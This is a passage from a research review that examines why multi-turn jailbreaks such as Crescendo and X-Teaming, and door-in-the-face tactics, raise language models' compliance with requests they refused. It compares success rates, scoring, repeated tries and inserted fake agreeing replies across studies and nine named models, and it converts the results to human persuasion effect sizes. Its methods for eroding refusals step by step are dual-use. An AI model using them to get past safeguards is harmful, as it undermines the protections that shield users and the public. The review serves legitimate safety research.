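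Judging every reply can also inflate the success rate of multi-turn attacks, because the judge has five chances to wrongly flag a reply as harmful in a five-turn conversation, instead of one. *SEMA* (2026), which describes a method for training attackers, avoids this by scoring only the final reply for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

### More turns, more tries

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and the attacker's use of feedback. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Although 88% is an upper limit on what repetition could achieve, the two rates alone provide no evidence that the conversation did more than allow extra tries.

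Repetition alone can have a large effect. Song and colleagues sent the same scripted conversations to each model up to ten times. Between one try and ten, success rose from 68% to 94% on Llama 3.1 8B, as scored by Llama Guard, and from 27% to 78% on the DeepSeek model, as scored by the GPT judge.

Weng and colleagues allowed three attempts per harmful request, and their attack used about 16 queries on average. The attack also revised the conversation whenever the target model refused or gave a weak answer. Without these repairs, success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B. The repairs made the escalation smoother, which might strengthen commitment, but they also gave the attacker more chances, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

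To measure the effect of repeated attempts, an evaluator would give the cold ask as many tries as the conversation gets. Zhang and colleagues held the number of exchanges equal between attacks, but they didn't compare the attacks with ten cold asks. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Its multi-turn procedure succeeded on 94% of requests with Llama 3 8B. Removing the dialogue history, so that the model received a series of separate messages, lowered the success rate by 25.5 points. The drop is good evidence that history matters, but the procedure still worked about 68% of the time when the model had no record of having agreed to anything. The separate messages weren't cold asks, because they softened the request and set up a role for the model, so wording as well as repetition could explain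 the 68%.

### Whether the turns have to be separate

Song and colleagues used MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 multi-turn prompts, to compare conversations with single messages that had the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap increased with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8 points. The conversations were scripted in advance, so their higher success couldn't have come from the attacker adapting to the replies.

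Even so, the comparison doesn't show that splitting a request into turns caused the improvement. A different system wrote the single messages, and it may have been worse at the job. Song and colleagues also built the collection by keeping conversations that had succeeded against a set of test models, but the single messages weren't filtered this way. The comparison also used the categories where single messages did worst, so the starting point was low and a large increase was more likely. A fairer test would keep the content of each conversation and change only how the model receives it.

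Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 conversations that human red teamers had used to get past safeguards. They put all the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, left out the model's replies, and tested three fixed layouts of that prompt on four models.

| Model | Original conversation | Single message, lowest of three layouts | Single message, highest of three layouts |
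|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% | 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 88.6% |

Across the twelve combinations of model and layout, the single message did about 2 points better on average, ranging from 7.8 points worse to 14.3 points better. Ha and colleagues get their headline gain of 17.5 points by taking the most harmful of the three replies for each conversation, which in effect compares three tries with one.

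The result again depends on how strict the scoring is. The percentages above count any reply that scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. If only a perfect score counts, the single message did worse in ten of the twelve combinations, by about 5 percentage points on average across all twelve. On GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 31.7% with separate turns to between 15.6% and 22.9% with a single message. Separate turns may therefore do little to elicit some harmful content but help to elicit a complete answer.

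This test removes the separate turns but doesn't entirely rule out commitment. The single prompt includes an instruction to answer the questions in order, so the model has already written answers to the earlier questions when it reaches the last one. If models tend to stay consistent with their own previous text, that tendency could affect the last answer even within one reply.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, kept the turns separate but tested how many of them an attack needs. They deleted messages from the beginning of successful attacks and sent the rest to the same model in a new conversation. For two-turn attacks, the shortest version that worked averaged 73% of the original length with one attack method and 68% with another. Because a two-turn attack can only be cut to half its length or not at all, these averages imply that the last message was enough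 by itself in about 54% and 64% of cases. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, about half of the messages were enough.

If the last message works alone, the model can't be complying to stay consistent with an earlier agreement. But Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to discover the later messages. Their method may also underestimate how much history an attack needs, because each shortened version gets a fresh try and some will succeed by luck. Sending the original request with no earlier turns is also different from sending the last message of an attack, which the attacker has had several turns to refine.

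Wei and colleagues also found that a longer history can make an attack less effective. They let failed five-turn attacks continue for five more turns. With X-Teaming, the average success rate across six models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose by 10.5 points when the attack resumed from its best point with all the earlier messages. It rose by 17.4 points when the attack kept only the messages needed to reach that point. This fits poorly with a simple commitment account, in which a longer record of cooperation should help. However, finding the shorter history takes extra runs, so part of the advantage could come from additional tries.

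### Whether the model has to have agreed

A person who signs a petition remembers doing it, but a language model in an ordinary chat has only the text of the conversation. It will usually treat words labelled as its own reply as its own, even if someone else wrote them. Researchers can therefore test whether a real agreement is necessary by inserting a reply in which the model appears to agree.

Weng and colleagues took attack conversations that had worked on one model and gave them to others. The attacks succeeded 64% to 85% of the time, although the new models had never granted any of the earlier requests. Success was higher, at 88% to 98%, when the attack built the conversation with the target model itself, but that kind of attack can also adjust to the model's refusals, which a borrowed conversation can't. So a model doesn't need to have agreed to the earlier requests for the attack to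 work, though it could still be keeping to an agreement that the text attributes to it.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, also tested the attack with nothing marking the earlier replies as the model's own. They studied five successful Crescendo conversations with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether it was processing harmful or harmless text. The longer the conversation, the more harmless the classifier rated the final reply. When they removed the attribution by pasting the whole conversation into one user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked.

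That favours context over consistency, because the text had the same effect when the model appeared to be reading somebody else's conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also blocked the influence of the earlier replies on the final one. In some conversations, the classifier then rated the final reply as more harmful. In others, the rating changed little, which suggests that the user's messages accounted for most of the effect in those conversations. Five conversations with one old model family are weak evidence, and the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the conversations and its training examples. But few other studies separate an earlier agreement from the words that express it.

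Li and colleagues kept the final request the same and changed the conversation before it. Inserting a refusal lowered compliance, especially when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening. Consistency predicts this, since a model that has just refused would go on refusing. But the refusal could also lower compliance by giving the model an example to imitate and displacing useful context. Two other results are harder to explain by consistency. Reordering the same scenes lowered compliance substantially, even though the model had agreed to just as much. Keeping the last two scenes also produced less compliance than keeping only the last one.

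Consistency also predicts that agreeing to an unrelated favour first will increase compliance with a later request. It did in the billboard experiment, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a harmless first question lowered compliance in models.

The table below lists the control that isolates each explanation and the studies that come closest to including it.

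| Explanation | Control | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Histories with the same content and length, in which the model has or hasn't granted the earlier request | None in full. Bullwinkel and colleagues relabel the model's replies, Weng and colleagues borrow them from another model, and Li and colleagues insert refusals |
| Context | The same final request with a different history, or the same content in one message | Li and colleagues, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Ha and colleagues, Wei and colleagues |
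| Attempts | As many tries for the cold ask as for the conversation | None in full. Zhang and colleagues equalise exchanges between attacks, and Song and colleagues report success after one, five and ten tries |
| Scoring | The same judge for the same part of each conversation, checked against people | Zhang and colleagues require three judges to agree, *SEMA* scores only final replies, and Song and colleagues check judges against people |

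No study in the table includes all four controls. Context is the explanation with the most direct support, and attempts and scoring can each explain large differences in particular studies. Commitment might also contribute, but the results of these experiments can all be explained without it.

### Two requests or a long campaign

In foot-in-the-door experiments, the experimenter writes both requests in advance, and the trial ends if the person refuses the large one. An automated attack may send a dozen or more messages, reword the ones that fail, and stop once the model complies. Its success rate can therefore reflect persistence as well as any foot-in-the-door effect.

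Reacting to the target's replies seems to matter a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Crescendo and X-Teaming write each new message after reading the target's latest reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages ahead and revise them when they fail. With both controls in place, Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on every model. When they replaced parts of Crescendo one at a time, changing how it generated its messages reduced its success the most. The attacks differ in other ways too, so adaptation may not be the only cause. In the experiments behind the human average of r = 0.17, the requester can't adapt in this way, so we can't use that average to estimate how a person would respond to an adaptive attack.

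The two versions also differ in how far apart the requests can be. Freedman and Fraser went directly from a small sign to a large billboard, which is the classic foot-in-the-door procedure. Weng and colleagues found that their attack on models worked much less well when it jumped from the mild early questions to the final request than when it kept the later, more closely related steps. Those later steps contain more relevant information as well as more recent agreements, so this result is again explained by context at least as well as by commitment.

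Only a model experiment that uses two fixed requests and tries each once can be compared directly with the human findings. The Wharton commitment condition comes closest, but its earlier chemistry exchange gave the model context as well as getting its agreement. A cleaner version would add two conditions of similar length. In one, the user would provide the same chemistry answer, and in the other, the model would grant an unrelated request. If compliance rose just as much when the user provided the answer, the model's agreement would be unnecessary for the effect. If compliance also rose after the unrelated request, that would be much better evidence of commitment than a 94% success rate from a conversation of many turns.

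## Does asking for less after a refusal work on models?

Door-in-the-face needs only two fixed requests, so it is simpler to test than a long attack. Jordan tested it on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026). Each model received a large request, wrote its own reply (usually a refusal), and then received a smaller version of the request. Compliance with the smaller request rose on four models, fell on three and didn't clearly change on the other two.

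### Sixty requests for an opinion

Each of Jordan's 60 test requests is for one negative opinion about a real organisation or group, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its long-standing problems. The answer isn't dangerous, but models often decline to name one. The larger version is a request to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed.

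Each smaller request appeared in four conditions:

- Cold ask: the smaller request alone.
- Refused larger request: the larger version first, then the smaller one.
- Harmless first question: a factual question on the same subject first, such as what services advertising agencies offer.
- Unrelated refusal: the larger version of a request on a different topic first.

The smaller request always came last and never changed, so the conditions differed only in the earlier exchange. Jordan ran each request ten times per condition on each model. Two models from other companies labelled every reply without being told which model or condition had produced it, and a reply counted as compliance only if both labelled it that way. Jordan also labelled 100 replies from an earlier screening stage, mostly difficult ones. The two judges agreed on 89 of these, and Jordan's label matched theirs on 81 of the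 89. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance.

Jordan treated the 60 requests, not the individual tries, as the sample. For each request, Jordan subtracted the cold-ask compliance rate from the rate after the larger request, then averaged the 60 differences. To get a confidence interval, Jordan drew 60 requests at random, with repeats allowed, thousands of times and recorded how much the average varied. Jordan also calculated how often an average this large would occur if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. For Opus 5, Anthropic's largest model in the study, the probability is less than one in a trillion.

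Adding requests narrows the interval more than adding tries. With 60 requests, going from one try to ten narrows the interval for Opus 5 from about ±13 points to ±9. With ten tries, going from 10 requests to 60 narrows it from ±19 to ±9. Jordan's use of many requests is an advantage over the Wharton study, which ran a single wording of each principle hundreds of times. But the 60 requests share one template, so the intervals don't cover the uncertainty about other kinds of request.

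### Gains on some models, losses on others

| Model | Change from the cold ask (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +36.5 | +28.2 to +45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +25.8 | +17.2 to +35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +16.7 | +8.2 to +25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +13.7 | +4.8 to +22.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +5.2 | −1.8 to +12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −2.2 | −6.0 to +1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −15.5 | −22.7 to −8.3 |
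| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −16.0 | −25.3 to −6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −23.0 | −31.5 to −15.2 |

Opus 5 granted 29.3% of the smaller requests when they were made on their own and 65.8% when they followed the larger one. GPT-5 mini showed no clear change, although in the Wharton study its compliance rose sharply after it had granted an easier request. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is the least certain, because the judges often disagreed about its replies. Its change could be anywhere from −27 to +18 points, depending on how those disagreements are resolved.

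Differences in baseline compliance can't explain why the two models' compliance changed in opposite directions. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with similar shares of the requests when no larger request came first. But for 29 of the 60 requests, compliance after a larger request rose on Opus 5 and fell on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose on both for only two. None of the 5,400 replies mentioned persuasion, so there's no sign that compliance fell because the models recognised the tactic, though a model could have recognised it without saying so.

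Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in 57.5% of the conversations and gave at least part of what the user wanted in the rest. After these full or partial answers, it granted the smaller request at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after an outright refusal. Some of the apparent door-in-the-face effect may therefore be closer to foot-in-the-door. But when Jordan kept only the conversations with a refusal and compared each request with its own cold-ask rate, the gain was 33.7 points (27.0 if every conversation counts equally). That comparison is weaker than the main one because it selects conversations by the model's response, but it suggests that partial answers don't account for most of the gain.

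### The effect of any earlier exchange

Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points (range 3.7 to 34.5). The drop was statistically clear on seven. The other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, had complied with less than 7% of requests made without the first question, so their compliance could not fall much further.

The choice of baseline therefore matters. Suppose a model complies 30% of the time with no prior exchange, 12% after a harmless question and 15% after refusing a larger request. The tactic lowers compliance by 15 points compared with no prior exchange, but appears to raise it by 3 points compared with the harmless question. Jordan calculates that using the harmless question as the baseline would change the conclusion for five of the nine models. These must be the five that didn't gain, because a lower baseline would only make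 the other four gains look larger. The harmless question matches the length of the conversation, but using it as the baseline would credit the tactic with reversing a drop in compliance that the extra exchange had caused.

It isn't clear why a harmless question has this effect. A factual answer may set a factual tone that makes a one-word opinion seem out of place. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a related drift when 12 models judged a series of items in one conversation. After mostly "no" verdicts, the models were more likely to say "no" again, and even an equal mix of "yes" and "no" pushed them towards "no". But the average shift was only about five points, and the models were judging items such as code, not refusing requests.

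Jordan ran the unrelated refusal in a second round, with new trials of the cold ask and the related refusal. The changes from the cold ask were within 2.5 points of those in the first round. The table shows compliance with the smaller request in the second round.

| Model | Cold ask | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
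| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

On every model, compliance was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was statistically clear on seven models. The smaller request therefore seems to work better when it is a retreat from the one the model has just refused. The models differ in how they react to having refused anything. An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on the five models that didn't gain overall. Haiku 4.5 gained about 12 points from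 the retreat, but this didn't make up for the 30 it lost by refusing.

The unrelated refusal also changes the subject, and that change alone could lower compliance. To separate the effect of the refusal from that of the subject change, the study would need to add a condition in which the model first answers a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

### Requests from public benchmarks

To see whether the result held for other requests, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to six of the models. When a model refused a prompt that the test's makers had labelled harmless, Jordan sent the prompt to it four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts got both refusals and answers, so most refusals were stable. The door-in-the-face test used the prompts that got both, which gave 399 model-request pairs, each tried once in each condition.

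No model clearly gained, and the largest rise was 4 points, on GPT-5 mini. Compliance fell by 13.3 points on Opus 5, with a confidence interval from −33.3 to +6.7. That interval is too wide to show that the tactic backfires on Opus 5 here, but it rules out anything like the 36.5-point gain on the opinion requests. Asking a harmless question first no longer lowered compliance, so that effect isn't a general feature of longer conversations. Across the six models, compliance was still 9.5 points higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one, though part of that difference came from conversations in which the model hadn't refused the larger request.

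Jordan didn't try the tactic on the prompts that the tests label harmful, so the results don't show whether a retreat could get a model to give dangerous help. They also cover only refusals that the model wrote itself. In the screening, a separate filter blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused 790. Rephrasing a conversation can't change how the model responds to a prompt that never reaches it.

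The benchmark requests are also for a different kind of content. Of the refused prompts that Jordan's classifiers agreed on, 91.7% were for something the user could put to use, such as instructions, while the opinion requests are only for a name. To test whether this mattered, Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic and sent each one four times. The models answered 263 of them all four times. Judging by their earlier refusals, they would have answered about 29 all four times if the rewriting had made no difference.

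This is strong evidence that the rewriting removed the refusals, but it doesn't test door-in-the-face, because the models hadn't refused anything first. It is also unsurprising that they explain a topic more readily than they provide instructions. Similarly, OpenAI's rules say its models should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully. Jordan had no control in which a rewrite still asked for the same usable content, so some of the change could have come from removing alarming words.

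The evidence that content changes the tactic's effect is weaker. In a test on six models with one try per condition, having the model refuse a larger request first raised compliance by 20.5 points on requests for explanations and similar content, and lowered it by 11.7 on requests for usable content. When Jordan repeated this on Haiku 4.5 with ten tries, the changes were +11.2 and −8.4 points, but both could have been due to chance. Pooling 39 requests for explanations and similar content across five models gave a gain of 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +17.7. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. Content also can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5's compliance fell by 16 points on the opinion requests, which don't ask for usable content.

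In people, door-in-the-face effects are found mostly when the request serves a good cause, but the cause doesn't seem to affect how often Haiku 4.5 refuses a request. When Jordan rewrote 100 requests so that only the beneficiary changed, the model refused the prosocial versions 74.8% of the time and the self-serving versions 76.5% of the time. These requests were made with no earlier request before them, so the cause could still affect how well asking for less after a refusal works.

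### Does a model stay within the scope of its refusal?

Jordan suggests that a model tends to keep to the policy it stated when it refused. For example, a model that declined to rank every advertising agency because it would only be guessing can name one agency as an opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declined to write instructions because they would be harmful, it will also refuse to write a shorter version, which is still harmful. The model is being consistent with its reason for refusing, so a smaller request succeeds only if that reason no longer applies.

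The reasons given for the refusals fit this account. Asking for less worked on Opus 5 for the opinion requests but not for the benchmark requests. Two AI coders agreed that 53 of 60 refusals of the opinion requests were about a lack of knowledge, while another coder attributed all 20 of the benchmark refusals it read to moral objections. But the two sets also differ in subject, wording and content, any of which could explain the difference. Jordan had planned a better test within the opinion requests, predicting that asking for less would work on Opus 5 only for those refused for lack of knowledge. The coders didn't agree on a moral objection for any of the 60 refusals, so there was no second group to compare.

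Some independent evidence suggests that models distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of small open models on 213 matched sets of prompts. Both kinds shared much of the same signal, while later stages of processing carried information about the reason for the refusal. If the shared signal carries over to the next reply, a model might refuse again whatever the reason was, but if the information about the reason carries over, it might refuse only when that reason still applies. The study didn't test follow-up requests, so it doesn't show which happens.

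Lack of knowledge also seems to be a rare reason for refusing harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models gave ethical reasons in 70% of their refusals and cited a lack of ability, which includes missing knowledge, in only 1%. If Jordan's account is right, the same objection would usually apply to a smaller harmful request.

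The account explains the unrelated refusals less well. Declining to rank airlines because it would be guesswork shouldn't rule out naming an advertising agency any more than declining to rank advertising agencies does. Yet the unrelated refusal left compliance lower than the related one did on all nine models, and almost at zero on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan adds a separate reaction to earlier refusals that varies between model families. That describes the results but doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal raises compliance on Opus 5 and lowers it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

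Other research suggests that such differences are common. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or "no" as the earlier answer of 22 open models, then asked a different question about the same subject. An earlier "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 12% to 100% of question pairs, depending on the model. Some negative effects are reasonable, since a model that has called chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But every model got the same questions, so the logical relationship between them can't explain such a wide range. In one model, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the instructions described it as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. That change is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards consistency.

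Models do seem to stick to an answer when the question stays the same. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that an answer planted in a model's earlier turn anchored its later answer, and that adding more explanation generally strengthened the effect. Refusals may persist too. On one dataset in Simhi, Barez and colleagues' *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), three open models refused about 90% of the time after refusing the previous question and about 33% of the time after answering it. But similar questions were grouped together, and a model might refuse two similar questions even in separate conversations. The effect shrank when the order was random, which fits either persistence or similarity between the questions.

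A model can still help after refusing, even if it did badly in Jordan's study. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose innocent requests looked harmful. Haiku 4.5's first replies supplied 20% of the harmless information the users needed. Over the whole conversation, it supplied 50% if the user explained their purpose, but 28.5% if the user only pushed back, rephrased the request or made small talk. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 23%, 57% and 31%. These results fit the idea that a request succeeds when the original objection no longer applies, but they also fit the simpler idea that models respond to relevant new information, which a smaller request usually doesn't supply.

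Jordan also examined the refusals, which often ended by offering something else. When the offer covered the smaller request, that request was much more likely to succeed (odds ratio 5.3). The association almost disappeared after accounting for the type of content and whether the model had really refused, and all five requests for usable content that matched an offer failed. A better test would insert the same refusal with and without the offer. Changing only the stated reason for the refusal, from guesswork to harm, would test the scope explanation more directly.

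### How far the results extend

The opinion requests are all in English and follow one pattern, and Jordan chose them using Opus 5. Opus 5 refused 116 of the 400 candidates at least once in four tries, and 60 of those made the final set. Jordan then measured the cold-ask rate again, so the gain doesn't come merely from choosing requests that Opus 5 had refused. But this selection makes the requests suit some models better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol always granted 26 of the 60 when asked cold, so those couldn't show a gain. Its compliance still fell by 13.5 points on the other 34. Requests chosen from the borderline refusals of GPT or Gemini models might produce a gain in those models that this set can't reveal.

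Asking the models to choose the requests probably wouldn't solve this. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write requests that it would refuse, only 9 of 40 passed the screening. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them from examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered, 28 of 40 passed.

A single author designed the study, and no other team has repeated it yet. Developers can change eight of the nine models without notice, so the figures describe those models as they were in August 2026. The ninth, GPT-5 mini, had a fixed version and was one of the two models on which the tactic had no clear effect.

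## Are the effects on models larger than those on people?

Opus 5 granted smaller requests 36.5 percentage points more often after refusing a larger one. Syntheses of human experiments on the same tactic report correlations and odds ratios, so comparing the results requires converting them to a common scale. On that scale, some models show effects several times the human average, but the average effect across models is no larger than the average across people. The studies also differ in ways that can change an odds ratio by a factor of two or more.

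### Converting between r, d and the odds ratio

The usual conversion goes through d, the standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Compliance is a yes or a no, so d needs an extra assumption: everyone has some hidden willingness to comply, and says yes when it passes a threshold. If that willingness follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) and the two groups are the same size, then

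$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} \qquad \ln(\text{OR}) = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}}\,d$$

where OR is the odds ratio and π/√3, about 1.81, is the standard deviation of the logistic distribution. In the other direction,

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(\text{OR}) \qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}$$

The pooled effect of foot-in-the-door on people is r = 0.17. This converts to an odds ratio of 1.87 (d = 0.34/0.985 = 0.345; ln(OR) = 1.81 × 0.345 = 0.626).

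The conversion is only approximate. If 41.5% of one group and 58.5% of the other comply, the two-by-two formula also gives r = 0.17, but the odds ratio is 1.99. This differs from the converted odds ratio because the two-by-two formula calculates r from the yes and no answers themselves, while the conversion treats r as a correlation with the hidden willingness to comply. The difference hardly matters for small effects, but for the Wharton commitment result, the compliance rates give an odds ratio of 5.5, while converting its r of 0.38 gives only 4.4. It's therefore better to use the compliance rates whenever a study reports them.

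### People and models in one table

The model figures come from Meincke and colleagues and from Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. An asterisk marks a value converted from the other measure because the synthesis reports only one of the two.

| Test | Without the tactic | With the tactic | r | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: foot-in-the-door, pooled | | | 0.17 | 1.9* |
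| People: foot-in-the-door, 1966 telephone experiment | 22% | 53% | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| People: door-in-the-face, 2001 synthesis | | | 0.10* | 1.46 |
| People: door-in-the-face, 2025 review, verbal | | | 0.14 | 1.7* |
| People: door-in-the-face, 2025 review, behaviour | | | 0.08 | 1.3* |
| People: door-in-the-face, original zoo trip | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| Models: seven principles, pooled | 35.3% | 51.3% | 0.16 | 1.9 |
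| Models: commitment | 47% | 83% | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5: door-in-the-face | 29.3% | 65.8% | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: door-in-the-face | 24.7% | 1.7% | −0.34 | 0.05 |
| Nine models: door-in-the-face, average rates | 25.9% | 30.5% | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The commitment and Opus 5 results are far above the pooled human figures. With commitment, compliance rose from 47% to 83%, while the human average for foot-in-the-door would raise it to about 62%. For Opus 5, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while the 2001 odds ratio for door-in-the-face would raise it to about 38%.

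But those are the largest percentage-point gains in their studies, while a human average includes both weak and strong versions of a technique. Averaging Jordan's nine models in the same way gives an odds ratio of 1.25, slightly below the human 1.46. Five of the nine are Anthropic models, so a different selection would change the average. The odds ratios vary widely between models, from 0.05 on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 6.9 on Opus 4.5, where compliance rose from 6.5% to 32.3%.

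Jordan describes the gain on Opus 5 as larger than the effect in the original door-in-the-face experiment. It is larger in percentage points (36.5 against 33.3) but smaller as an odds ratio (4.6 against 5.0). The original experiment had only about 24 students in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 19, so the ranking means little.

The odds of compliance fell 19-fold on Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose 4.6-fold on Opus 5, but the two correlations are about the same size. Gemini's odds ratio makes the effect look more extreme than it is, because a few replies can change an odds ratio a lot when compliance is near zero. Gemini complied in about 10 of 600 conversations after the larger request, and if it had complied in five more, the fall would have been 13-fold.

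### Why the comparison is unreliable

The pooled Wharton odds ratio matches the human figure for foot-in-the-door almost exactly, but the two have different baselines. The control group in the human experiments usually hears only the target request, whereas most of the Wharton controls add a scene. The tactics succeeded 51.3% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the bare question, which is an odds ratio of only 1.2.

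The requests also differ, since most human experiments ask for help with a good cause. There is some evidence that people react differently when the cause is bad. In the Polish experiment with the parking petition, door-in-the-face lowered compliance (odds ratio 0.24). If that result is typical, the human averages are too high a benchmark for requests that a model ought to refuse, and the gap between Opus 5 and people is wider than it appears in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then look less unusual. Jordan acknowledges that the human syntheses would predict little effect for requests like those in the study, which serve no good cause and arrive as text.

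Models normally agree to help with good causes, such as by drafting a fundraising letter, without any persuasion, so no tactic could raise their compliance. Researchers use objectionable requests partly because models refuse them.

Screening out the requests that models always grant or always refuse, as the Wharton team did, pushes the model estimates up. Psychologists also choose requests that some people grant and others refuse, but they can't usually screen out the people who would always say yes or always say no. Suppose that a tactic multiplies everyone's odds of complying by 5.5, and that the population contains equal numbers of three types of people:

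| Type | Without the tactic | With the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 5% | 22% |
| Undecided | 50% | 85% |
| Willing | 95% | 99% |
| All three | 50% | 69% |

The odds ratio is 5.5 for every person in the population but only 2.2 for the population as a whole. An experimenter who tested only the undecided would report 5.5. So a tactic could have the same effect on each person as on a model and still look less than half as strong in a human experiment. This dilution also affects the Wharton figures, because Meincke and colleagues found that baseline compliance still varied widely among their six substances. But they had removed the most extreme cases, which no human study in the table could do.

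Repeating a prompt makes an estimate more precise but doesn't make it larger. The 500 conversations in each Wharton cell are repeated samples from one model, so they aren't equivalent to a sample of 500 people. Bose uses the term "population collapse" for mistakenly treating such samples as a population. The human equivalent of the Wharton design would be to ask one person the same question 500 times, wiping their memory after each answer. The estimate would be precise for that person, who might be quite unlike everybody else.

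Complying also demands more of a person than of a model. A student who agrees to the zoo trip commits two hours and may not turn up, and *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found a weaker effect on behaviour than on verbal agreement. A model that agrees to answer a question normally answers in the same reply and gives up nothing by doing so. Neither human figure is an exact counterpart to the model's compliance, because the reply delivers what was requested but consists only of words.

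### When models stand in for human participants

In a separate line of research, researchers give models the materials from human experiments and ask them to respond as participants would. If the models respond like people but more strongly, that could help explain the larger figures in the table.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects replicated, as did 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Replication was less common for studies of race, gender and ethics. The effects were also too large, about two to three times the human ones on the Fisher z scale. Fisher's z is a transformation of r that is nearly equal to r when r is small:

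$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Inflating the human foot-in-the-door figure of 0.17 by that much would give an r between 0.33 and 0.47. The Wharton commitment result of 0.38 falls within this range. This may be a coincidence, but a commitment effect of that size needn't reflect a particular susceptibility to persuasion, because models exaggerate many kinds of effect when they stand in for people.

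The models also produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original study had found none. Cui and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because the models' answers varied less. If a message raises an average rating by half a point, for example, d is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 2 and 0.5 when it is 1. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects because their human samples were too small.

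Researchers can increase the spread of answers by assigning each simulated participant a persona, a short description of who they are. In pilot results from Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large. That makes the standard deviation about 1.55 times as large, so the same raw difference would give a d of about 0.32 instead of 0.5.

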